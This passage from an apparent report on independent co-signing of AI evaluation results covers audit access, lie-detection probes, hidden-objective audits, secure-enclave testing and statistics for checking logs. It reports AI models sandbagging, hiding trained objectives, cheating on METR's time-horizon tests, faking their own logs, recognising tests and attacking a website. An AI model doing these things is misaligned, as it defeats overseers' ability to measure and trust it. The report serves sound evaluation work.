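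Fine-tuning was still very useful. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. But a signer that wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't have to decide whether it was hiding anything. If the hacking score rises from 38 to 47 after light fine-tuning, the model is over the limit of 40 either way. However, Taylor and colleagues built their sandbaggers to perform properly when given a password, and such models may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities without having been trained to.

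### Trading access for data and compute

Developers are more willing to answer extra queries than to reveal a model's internals, so it would help to know when extra queries can substitute for access to the internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests this with simulated audits, using a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. The audits varied how much of the target model the probe could access, how many queries it could make (data) and how many adjustable parameters it had (compute). Each combination was run 64 times.

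In the fairness audits, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, as an auditor might for a model that screens job applicants. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers to audit, each making a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. The probe had between 500 and 200,000 parameters and made between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. At the lowest level of access it received only the prediction. Higher levels added access to the raw score behind the prediction, then to the classifier's three hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

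Access to activations cut the average error in estimating the gap, which can range from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. A signer checking a fairness score should therefore ask for a generous query limit before asking for activations.

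The manipulation audits tested whether the probe could catch a dishonest developer. The developer either returned the model's real answer to a query or substituted the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe across 1,500 classifiers by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

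With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.69, so even full access left a lot of manipulation undetected. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little and a larger probe rarely helped at all, so neither could replace access for this task. However, a signer who runs the model independently gives the developer less opportunity to swap the answers.

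For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe's input was the question and the reply, and in some runs also a summary of the token probabilities or one or more hidden layers. The researchers trained it on 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations.

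Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer further from the output raised it by 0.01 or less. More conversations partly made up for missing access. Increasing the number from 100 to 3,000 raised the AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers, but by only about 0.06 with them. Even so, 3,000 conversations without a hidden layer gave 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 from 100 conversations with one. Using 3,000 conversations and a hidden layer gave 0.98. With the most data, a probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

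The results behind these averages differed widely between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised the Mistral score by 0.21. Mistral's model was also the only one for which enough data could make up for the missing layers. A minimum-access rule based on one model could easily be wrong for another.

The results for unfamiliar lies matter most to a signer. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from and 0.67 on other kinds. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on lies in which a model under pressure changed its usual answer. For this kind of lie, adding hidden layers to token probabilities made detection somewhat worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details peculiar to its training examples. Seth and Sankarapu cite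 tests in which similar probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. A signer who relies on such a figure should check that the probe has also caught kinds of deception it wasn't trained on.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent every audit and that better-designed probes might do more with the same resources. The fairness and manipulation audits used tiny models, so we can infer little about a frontier system from their exact numbers. "Compute" in the study means the size of the probe, whereas most of a signer's compute goes to running the model under test. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform. The probes also learned from labelled examples, which a signer won't have for an undiscovered kind of deception. Still, they are right in their main practical recommendation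 that an agreement should specify access, data and compute together, for the particular question the signer has to answer.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the question, a blind auditing game in which several teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not.

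That supports Casper's argument, but the successful team had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and either could have been decisive. Seth and Sankarapu describe the losing team as the one without access to the data, so the data may have mattered at least as much as the internals. A signer looking for hidden objectives should therefore ask for both.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger experiment, complicates the earlier evidence. Researchers, most of them connected with Anthropic, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many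 varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format.

White-box tools did worse. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised success only from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, and on the models trained most robustly against confessing, they often lowered it. One method, which altered the activations to push the model towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The agent sometimes failed to use a tool enough, to separate its signal from the noise, or to turn the evidence into a good guess.

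The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a team of experts might have used the internals much better. But the experiment is a good reason to ask what a signer would do with deeper access. If it can't name the test it would run on the activations, its time may be better spent on a wider range of prompts. The best tool also required bypassing the chat format, which chat products don't normally allow, so a signer should explicitly ask for permission to do this.

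### The four AI Assurance Levels

The access levels above describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues rate audits of whole companies. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Example of what it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
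| AAL-1, limited; possible now | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with reasoning and token scores; filters can be switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that are hard to draw out; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate; early to mid-2026 with investment | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced internal tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
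| AAL-3, high; perhaps early 2027 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high; perhaps late 2027 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Completely new ways to evade checks |

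Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their target period for AAL-2 has passed.

The main reason for examining the whole company is to avoid what the paper calls an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about what matters. A public model may be well protected while the developer's own staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. The developer might also give the public model a new tool the day after the audit ends. A co-signature on a single result avoids this error only if it names the exact version tested and makes no claim about anything else.

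A signer of one result can use parts of AAL-2 without auditing the company. It could reproduce a sample of the developer's tests, inspect the logs from those tests and check that the model it received matches the one on sale. This would cost much less than a million dollars if the claim is narrow enough.

The labels AL1 and AAL-1 are easy to confuse, but they come from different papers and measure different things. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind token probabilities, in their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. A signer should list exactly what it could see and do, because "grey-box access" alone could mean different things.

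### Leaks, security and staff time

Deeper access is riskier for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its design, and someone with enough access to its internals might be able to reconstruct part of the weights. A signer that studies the classifiers learns how to get past them, and a criminal could use its notes to do the same. A helpful-only model could assist a cyberattack if the wrong person got hold of it.

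These are serious risks, but a signer without internal access can also cause some of them. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and train imitations of a model. The important questions are how much extra risk a particular kind of access creates and how much of that risk a safeguard can remove.

Many white-box tests can run through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. The developer can give each tester an account that expires automatically, restrict it to what the test needs and record every action. For the most sensitive material, testers can work in the developer's offices on monitored computers. Companies considering a merger use a similar arrangement, in which a "clean team" sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict. Confidentiality agreements add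 legal penalties for leaks, and secure hardware may eventually hide the model from the signer and the signer's questions from the developer.

The signer needs protection as well as the developer. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that also stop the developer from observing the tests. Otherwise, the developer could train its next model on the questions, and the signer would then have to write new ones.

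In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR ran a pilot at Anthropic a year later, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI that summer, so developers' unwillingness was probably at least part of the obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, reports broad academic agreement that secure procedures can make deeper access possible, and a gap between what is possible and what companies have put in place. These findings are a fair reply to a developer who says that nobody knows how to give deeper access safely, but a weaker one to a small developer, who may have no one with the experience to set up the safeguards.

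The objection about staff time is harder to answer. Someone has to prepare the model, answer questions, check what leaves the building and supervise visitors, often just before a release, when everyone is busy. A developer can reduce the burden by appointing one person to handle the signer's requests and starting from a standard contract. It can also choose a narrower claim, since confirming one score takes far less of its engineers' time than opening up its monitoring systems.

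Developers may also worry that a signer will find something embarrassing or unlawful that is unrelated to the test. The two sides can agree in advance how to handle such discoveries, but no safeguard should guarantee that they stay secret.

The September paper on embedded assessments suggests a sensible rule for disputes: the developer should grant any further access the signer requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the signer that reason. Brundage and colleagues add that when a company refuses without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. At the very least, the signer should limit its claim to what it saw.

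### What to disclaim when access is missing

No standard sets minimum access claim by claim, so the minimums here are judgements based on the available evidence.

| Claim | Minimum access | What the signer must disclaim without it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer counted its score correctly | Complete logs of every run, with the scoring rules | That the reported number matches what the model did |
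| The score comes out again | The same version of the model, the harness, prompts and settings, and enough queries for repeat runs | That anyone outside the company has reproduced the result |
| The model can do a certain task | Outputs, including at least one success the signer can verify | That the ability is real rather than reported |
| The gap between two groups is below a stated size | Outputs and a large number of queries | That the estimate is precise enough to support the limit |
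| The safeguards stop dangerous requests | The system as customers will get it, a version with the safeguards off, and time to attack both | That the safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, explain the result |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without refusals, raw reasoning, fine-tuning, information about training, and at least 20 business days | That the score is an upper limit on what the model can do |
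| The model has no hidden objective | Activations, fine-tuning and training data, plus tests on known hidden objectives; even these can't prove absence | Any conclusion beyond "we did not find one with these methods" |
| The company's monitoring of its own agents works | Live systems, logs, and staff who can speak freely | That practice matches the written policy |
| The company has no undisclosed models or training runs | Full computing records and continuous monitoring, which nobody can yet provide reliably | Any knowledge of systems the developer did not show it |

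## Stating the result and checking it before signing

Once the signer has the access it needs, it has to agree with the developer on exactly which result it is checking. "The model scored 38%" doesn't specify which version was tested, which tools it had or how many tries it got. If the signer's re-run gives 45%, the developer can reply that the signer ran a different test.

### What the signed statement fixes

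The statement has to specify nine things. The entries below continue the invented hacking example from the point where the signer has found the five answers that the scoring program wrongly rejected.

| Item | What the statement could say |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The version saved on 3 March, with the hash of its weights |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals in place, classifiers off |
| Task set | All 100 exercises of version 2.1 |
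| Harness | The developer's agent software, exact code version given, with a terminal and no internet access |
| Elicitation effort | One attempt per exercise, up to 5 million tokens each, prompts tuned on other exercises |
| Scoring rule | Solved if the model submits the secret string, ignoring spaces at either end |
| Uncertainty | 43 of 100, with a 95% interval of 34% to 53% |
| Exclusions | Two crashed runs restarted, no other runs left out |
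| Depth of checking | Re-scored all 100 logs and re-ran 20 exercises, but did not assess whether they predict real attacks |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so anyone who later gets the weights can tell whether they are the ones the signer meant.

The exact checkpoint matters because a model can change a great deal during training. Apollo Research examined several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, after giving them extra training on synthetic documents. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the program grading it over the developer's preferences 87% of the time. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% of the time, according to the research group MINT. A signed result for one of these checkpoints would have been little evidence about the other.

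The stated exclusions have to cover whole models as well as single runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tried 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. MINT identifies the developer as Meta. If 27 equally good variants, each with a true success rate of 38%, took separate 100-exercise tests, the best would score about 48 on average by luck alone. A signer who saw only that variant's logs would find nothing wrong with them.

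The interval in the table is the range of scores that would be plausible if the developer had drawn 100 other exercises of the same kind. In ISED's example, 83 correct answers out of 100 give a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The interval for the corrected hacking score includes the policy's limit of 40, so the statement should specify whether the limit applies to the score or to its interval. Running each exercise several times would average out chance variation in the model's results on those exercises, but it wouldn't show how the model does on others.

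### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning.

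METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting attempts that broke the rules or exploited a loophole as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

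All three figures come from the same model, tasks and logs. Each is a fair answer to a slightly different question, but none shows what Sol would have done if it had been unable to cheat. A model that takes a shortcut may or may not be able to do the task honestly, so the usual rule could understate its ability. METR was right to say that it did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and a signer should be willing to reach the same conclusion. If a developer had published a signed result of "11.3 hours" without stating the rule on cheating, readers could not have known that another rule gave a result 24 times as high.

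The developer and signer should agree on such a rule, and on the terms of publication, before testing. METR also said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. A signed statement should disclose any such right of review or approval alongside the result.

### How the harness changes a score

The choice of harness can also change a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness used compaction, a way of preserving the information a model needs as a run gets longer. A harness without compaction would have understated what the model could do. The playbook also cites a published evaluation in which switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, changed both the score and the cost on the same benchmark.

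Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness and 90% with one its developer built for it. Both scores are correct. The 60% is fairer to compare with other models' scores from the standard harness, while the 90% is better evidence of what this model can do. It would be misleading to compare the 90% with a competitor's standard-harness score, or to cite the 60% as the most the model can do.

A useful rule from OpenAI is that an evaluation report should first state which kind of claim it makes. A comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each model, and either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. A claim about a model's full ability needs the strongest harness that a capable user would reasonably use. A claim about safeguards needs the strongest credible attack.

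### What the reporting standards add

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts and provide a three-page template. Their checklist covers most of the nine items, from the exact model version to the number of runs. It also includes what result would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out, and any notable disagreement about the interpretation. Many developers leave out such details.

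STREAM's rule for dangerous details comes close to a co-signature. If a detail could help someone misuse a model, the developer withholds it from the public, shows it to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report. But STREAM covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test could meet every requirement if it were thoroughly documented.

Few published results come near this level of detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers evaluation results from many sources into one format and flags what is missing. They applied it to roughly 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Most omitted the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. No test of an AI agent recorded both its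 plan and its limits.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

The last figure sounds worse than it is, because the 5% threshold ignores chance. If the true success rate were 50%, two honest runs on separate sets of 100 tasks would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. But the missing settings are a serious problem, since nobody can tell whether chance explains a gap without knowing how each party ran the test.

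The most useful guidance on keeping records is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a group of government institutes from ten members, including the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States. It completed the guidance around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to keep complete logs, record the model version, the company serving it and the exact version of the test code, say whether safeguards were on, and label each run as debugging, development or final. The guidance deals mainly with automatically graded questions and formally excludes agent tests such as the hacking exercises, although many of its practices apply to them too.

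OpenAI's playbook covers agents better, but it is a developer's advice on how others should test developers. OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least one run through Codex, its own coding product. This is reasonable for OpenAI's models, because many customers use them that way. For a comparison with another company's models, the signer should first check that Codex suits those models equally well.

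### Confirming the model and reading the logs

The signer first checks whether it has the right model. If it has the weights, it can compute their hash. Otherwise it can put a few hundred ordinary prompts to the test version and the public product, with the same safeguards on both, and compare the answers. They won't match word for word, since a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, so the signer has to compare how often each version gives a particular kind of answer. This method may miss small changes to the model.

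A signer may also have the right model but not be running it properly. The International Network warns that compressed weights, software bugs or badly formatted prompts can change a model's behaviour without producing an obvious error. It suggests checking early results against scores the developer has already published. A signer should do this with a different benchmark from the one it is verifying, because it can't assume that the developer's score on that one is correct.

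The next check is to count the final records in the logs. With 100 exercises and one attempt at each, there should be 100. More than that suggests that somebody repeated the failures, and fewer suggests that records are missing. The developer's server or billing records can provide a second count, which is useful because the people who ran the test didn't write those records, and because an agent can tamper with its own logs, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked parts of theirs in the Hugging Face attack.

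A signer that can't read everything should choose records at random after the developer has handed over the full set. If 5% of the records are false, the chance that one random check misses is 0.95, and the chance that *n* checks all miss is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The signer wants that to be no more than 5%:

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

If 5% of the records are false, a signer who checks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 1% are false, the signer must check 299 for the same chance. These figures assume a large set of records. In a set of 100 with five false ones, 45 checks are enough, because each sound record the signer rules out raises the share of false ones among those left.

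The calculation also assumes that the signer recognises every false record it checks. If it notices only 60% of them, the share of records it can identify as false falls from 5% to 3%, and it needs 99 checks instead of 59. If the developer chooses which records to show, no number of checks gives this assurance.

### Re-scoring and re-running

The signer re-scores the test by applying the agreed rule to the logged answers, preferably with a scoring program it wrote itself, because the developer's program would reject the same five answers again. If an AI model graded the answers, the signer also needs that model's instructions and its record of each judgement. People should grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the AI's grades, and the statement should report how often their grades matched the AI's.

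A re-run needs a test for deciding whether two scores really differ. Suppose the developer reports that its model solved 24 of 200 tasks, or 12%, and the signer's run solves 40 of 200, or 20%. Each side drew its own 200 tasks at random from the same large pool. If the model's true success rate was the same in both runs, the best estimate of it is 64 of 400, or 16%. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly the size of gap that chance tends to produce, is:

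√(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.037

Dividing the gap of 0.08 by 0.037 gives a *z* of about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't show which side made a mistake. For example, the signer may have given the model twice as many tokens.

The calculation is wrong if both sides used the same 200 tasks. Some tasks are easy and some are nearly impossible, so the two runs will agree on most of them whatever else differs. The useful information is in the tasks where they disagree. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only those:

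*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of tasks that only the signer's run solved, and *c* is the number that only the developer's run solved. With scores of 40 and 24, *b* − *c* is always 16, but *z* depends on how many tasks both runs solved.

| Solved in both runs | Only in the signer's (*b*) | Only in the developer's (*c*) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 3.3 |
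| 0 | 40 | 24 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the signer's run solved every task that the developer's run solved, plus 16 more, which would almost never happen by chance. The signer can work this out only if the developer releases a result for each task.

Safeguard tests often end with no failures. If a signer makes *n* independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. This is close to 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3. The bound is about 1% after 300 failed attempts and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000, the figure given earlier. The same rule applies to the logs, where 59 clean records rule out a rate of false records much above 5%.

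The rule assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attacks were ten rewordings each of 30 ideas, and rewording made no difference, the signer effectively made 30 attempts and the bound is about 10%. The rule also assumes repeated draws from a fixed set of attacks, whereas a human attacker learns from each failure and changes tactics.

### Contamination, cheating and weak elicitation

A re-run can reproduce a misleading score perfectly. The signer therefore has to check whether the model was trained on the answers, whether it cheated, and whether the test brought out its full ability.

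Contamination means that the test questions or answers, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data or that the model could access them during the test. The signer can check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A better check is to keep some tasks private and compare the model's scores on the public and private sets. If a model solves 60% of 200 public tasks and 45% of 200 private ones, *z* is about 3, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The signer still has to show that the private tasks are no harder, for instance by having people attempt both sets.

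The signer looks for cheating by reading transcripts of the successes, starting with those that seem too quick or too good. The model may have found an answer file in the test environment, searched for solutions online or disabled the program that checked its work. When METR tested an earlier model, GPT-5.4, the first estimate of its time horizon was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting the test, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Another AI model can scan thousands of transcripts for cheating, but people need to check a sample of its results, including transcripts where it found none.

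Weak elicitation is harder to spot because the logs show only ordinary failures. The simplest check is to give the model more resources and see whether its score rises. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. If a score is still rising, a signer can sign it as a lower bound or as the result at that budget, but not as the model's limit. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20, a patient attacker pays about $1,000 per success, which makes the 2% success rate much less reassuring.

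The signer has to tune its prompts on tasks that don't count toward the final score, or the prompts may suit only the scored tasks. The international guidance suggests trying out ideas on two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the rest, and using the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they suit a large question bank better than a set of 100 exercises. If about 25 exercises were left for the final test and 10 were solved, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 23% to 59%. A signer with only 100 exercises would do better to tune on similar ones from elsewhere and keep all 100 for the final score.

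A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. A signer should report both the reassuring behaviour and the signs of suspicion.

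### The double-blind test of Gemini

A signer that keeps its questions private usually has to reveal them when it runs the test, because it sends them to the developer's servers. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, but developers almost never do. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a third approach with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit headed by Miles Brundage. Its questions came from MLCommons, an industry and research group that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

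The test used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It can also produce an attestation, which is a signed list of hashes showing what software is running inside. The manufacturer's certificates let outsiders check that the signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

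1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its attestation and checks that the expected software is running.
4. If their programs have to work closely together, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to develop against.
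5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A separate program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whomever they have agreed on.

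In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and AVERI never saw the weights. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software for submitting and approving the code. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test the same way, with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, had no secrets to protect because it used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

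The pilot fell short of the full design in ways that matter to a signer. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection and outside the list of approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its published source, because each build uses private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

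An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is probably true, and nothing suggests that Google tried. But the claim rests partly on trusting Google, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with a different body checking the attestation, would remove much of the need for that trust.

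Readers also did not learn how Gemini performed. According to MINT, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The technical report does not give a score, the number of questions or the rate of harmful answers. It places the questions in version 1.0 of the benchmark series and the hazard categories in version 1.4, without explaining how the two are related. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free model credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

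The pilot is therefore good evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show whether Gemini is safe. It used a small model that fits on a single chip, while the largest models would need a cluster of protected machines. For such a test to become a co-signature, the two sides would have to agree in advance to publish the score, whatever it was, along with the nine items above.

### What cryptographic proofs can show

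Other techniques can support a result while relying less on the people who ran the test. The easiest is for the developer to publish hashes of the weights, tasks and harness before the test, and of the logs immediately afterwards. Anyone who later receives these files can confirm that nobody has changed them, but not that the files produced the score.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues also rely on secure hardware in *Attestable Audits*. Their system, which they have prototyped, runs a benchmark in an enclave and then lets users verify that the model answering them is the one that passed. This would help with a problem the Gemini pilot left open, which is that an enclave alone doesn't show that the weights inside are the ones customers get.

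A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer first commits to a set of weights by publishing something like a hash. It then produces a proof that those weights gave a certain answer to a certain question. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. But the developer normally has to see the question to produce the proof, so this method, unlike an enclave, doesn't keep the signer's questions secret.

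| Method | What it shows | What readers still have to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | The files have not changed since publication | That these files produced the score | Almost nothing |
| Secure enclave | The approved software ran on genuine protected hardware | The chip maker, the cloud provider and any code nobody inspected | Under 5% more computing, plus legal work and code review |
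| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave this answer to this question | That the developer included every run, and that the proof software is sound | Far more computing than running the model |

The 5% figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues cite it but report no measurement of their own. They say legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

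Zero-knowledge proofs take too much extra computing to be practical for a long test of a large model. If, for illustration, producing a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as running the model, a test that cost $2,000 to run would cost about $2 million to prove. The actual multiple varies with the model and the method. At NVIDIA's figure, running the same test in an enclave would add at most $100 in computing costs.

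Random checks can reduce the number of proofs needed. The developer publishes a hash of every answer, the signer then picks 59 answers at random, and the developer proves only those. If 5% of all the answers didn't come from the committed weights, at least one of the 59 proofs would probably fail. This works best for single questions and answers. In a hacking exercise, a proof of the model's calculations doesn't cover the target computer, the tools or what the agent did with them.

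These methods prove that a computation took place as described, but not that the test measures the right thing. If the developer had run its original hacking test in a perfect enclave, the attestation would have confirmed that the scoring program ran as written and returned 38, while marking the five correct answers wrong. Even a flawless scoring program wouldn't show whether solving puzzles predicts a successful attack on a real network. Someone who knows how such attacks work has to read the exercises, compare them with what attackers do, and say in the statement which parts of an attack the exercises leave out.

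## Holding the signer to account

A signer can do all of this carefully and still be wrong, or skip most of it and sign anyway. Neutral payment and random assignment make a false signature less tempting. Duties that continue after signing add risk because, in the candour model, they raise *p*, the chance that someone discovers a false signature, or *L*, what the signer then loses.

### Duties that continue after signing

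At least one responsible person should sign by name. METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), names three people, but its November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), credits only the organisation. Naming someone raises *L* because a bad signature stays on a person's record when they change jobs, whereas an organisation can close or rename itself. From 2009, the lead partner on a British audit had to sign in their own name, and the accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found that audits then improved and became more expensive. A later American rule only requires firms to disclose the partner's name, and early research on it found little change.

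Keeping records raises *p*, because a fault may surface long after the test. US auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI security tests, recommends a dated record of every run, including the harness version, network settings, permitted targets and safeguards. The signer should keep its own copy, since a developer could lose its records or delete inconvenient ones.

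A second evaluator could also back-check the signer's work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose a neutral body draws one signature in five for back-checking, and each check exposes 80% of false signatures. The chance of exposure then rises from 5% in the earlier example to about 20%, and the loss needed to make honesty more profitable than a false signature falls to about $4 million. The signer must not know in advance which results the body will draw, or it can save its best work for those.

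Users, employees and other evaluators may notice faults that a back-check misses. A complaints route raises *p* by giving them somewhere to take the evidence, with a deadline for a reply and an appeal to someone other than the signer. It should also be open to people harmed by the test itself. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in an alignment evaluation involving the firm Trajectory Labs targeted Epoch AI's website.

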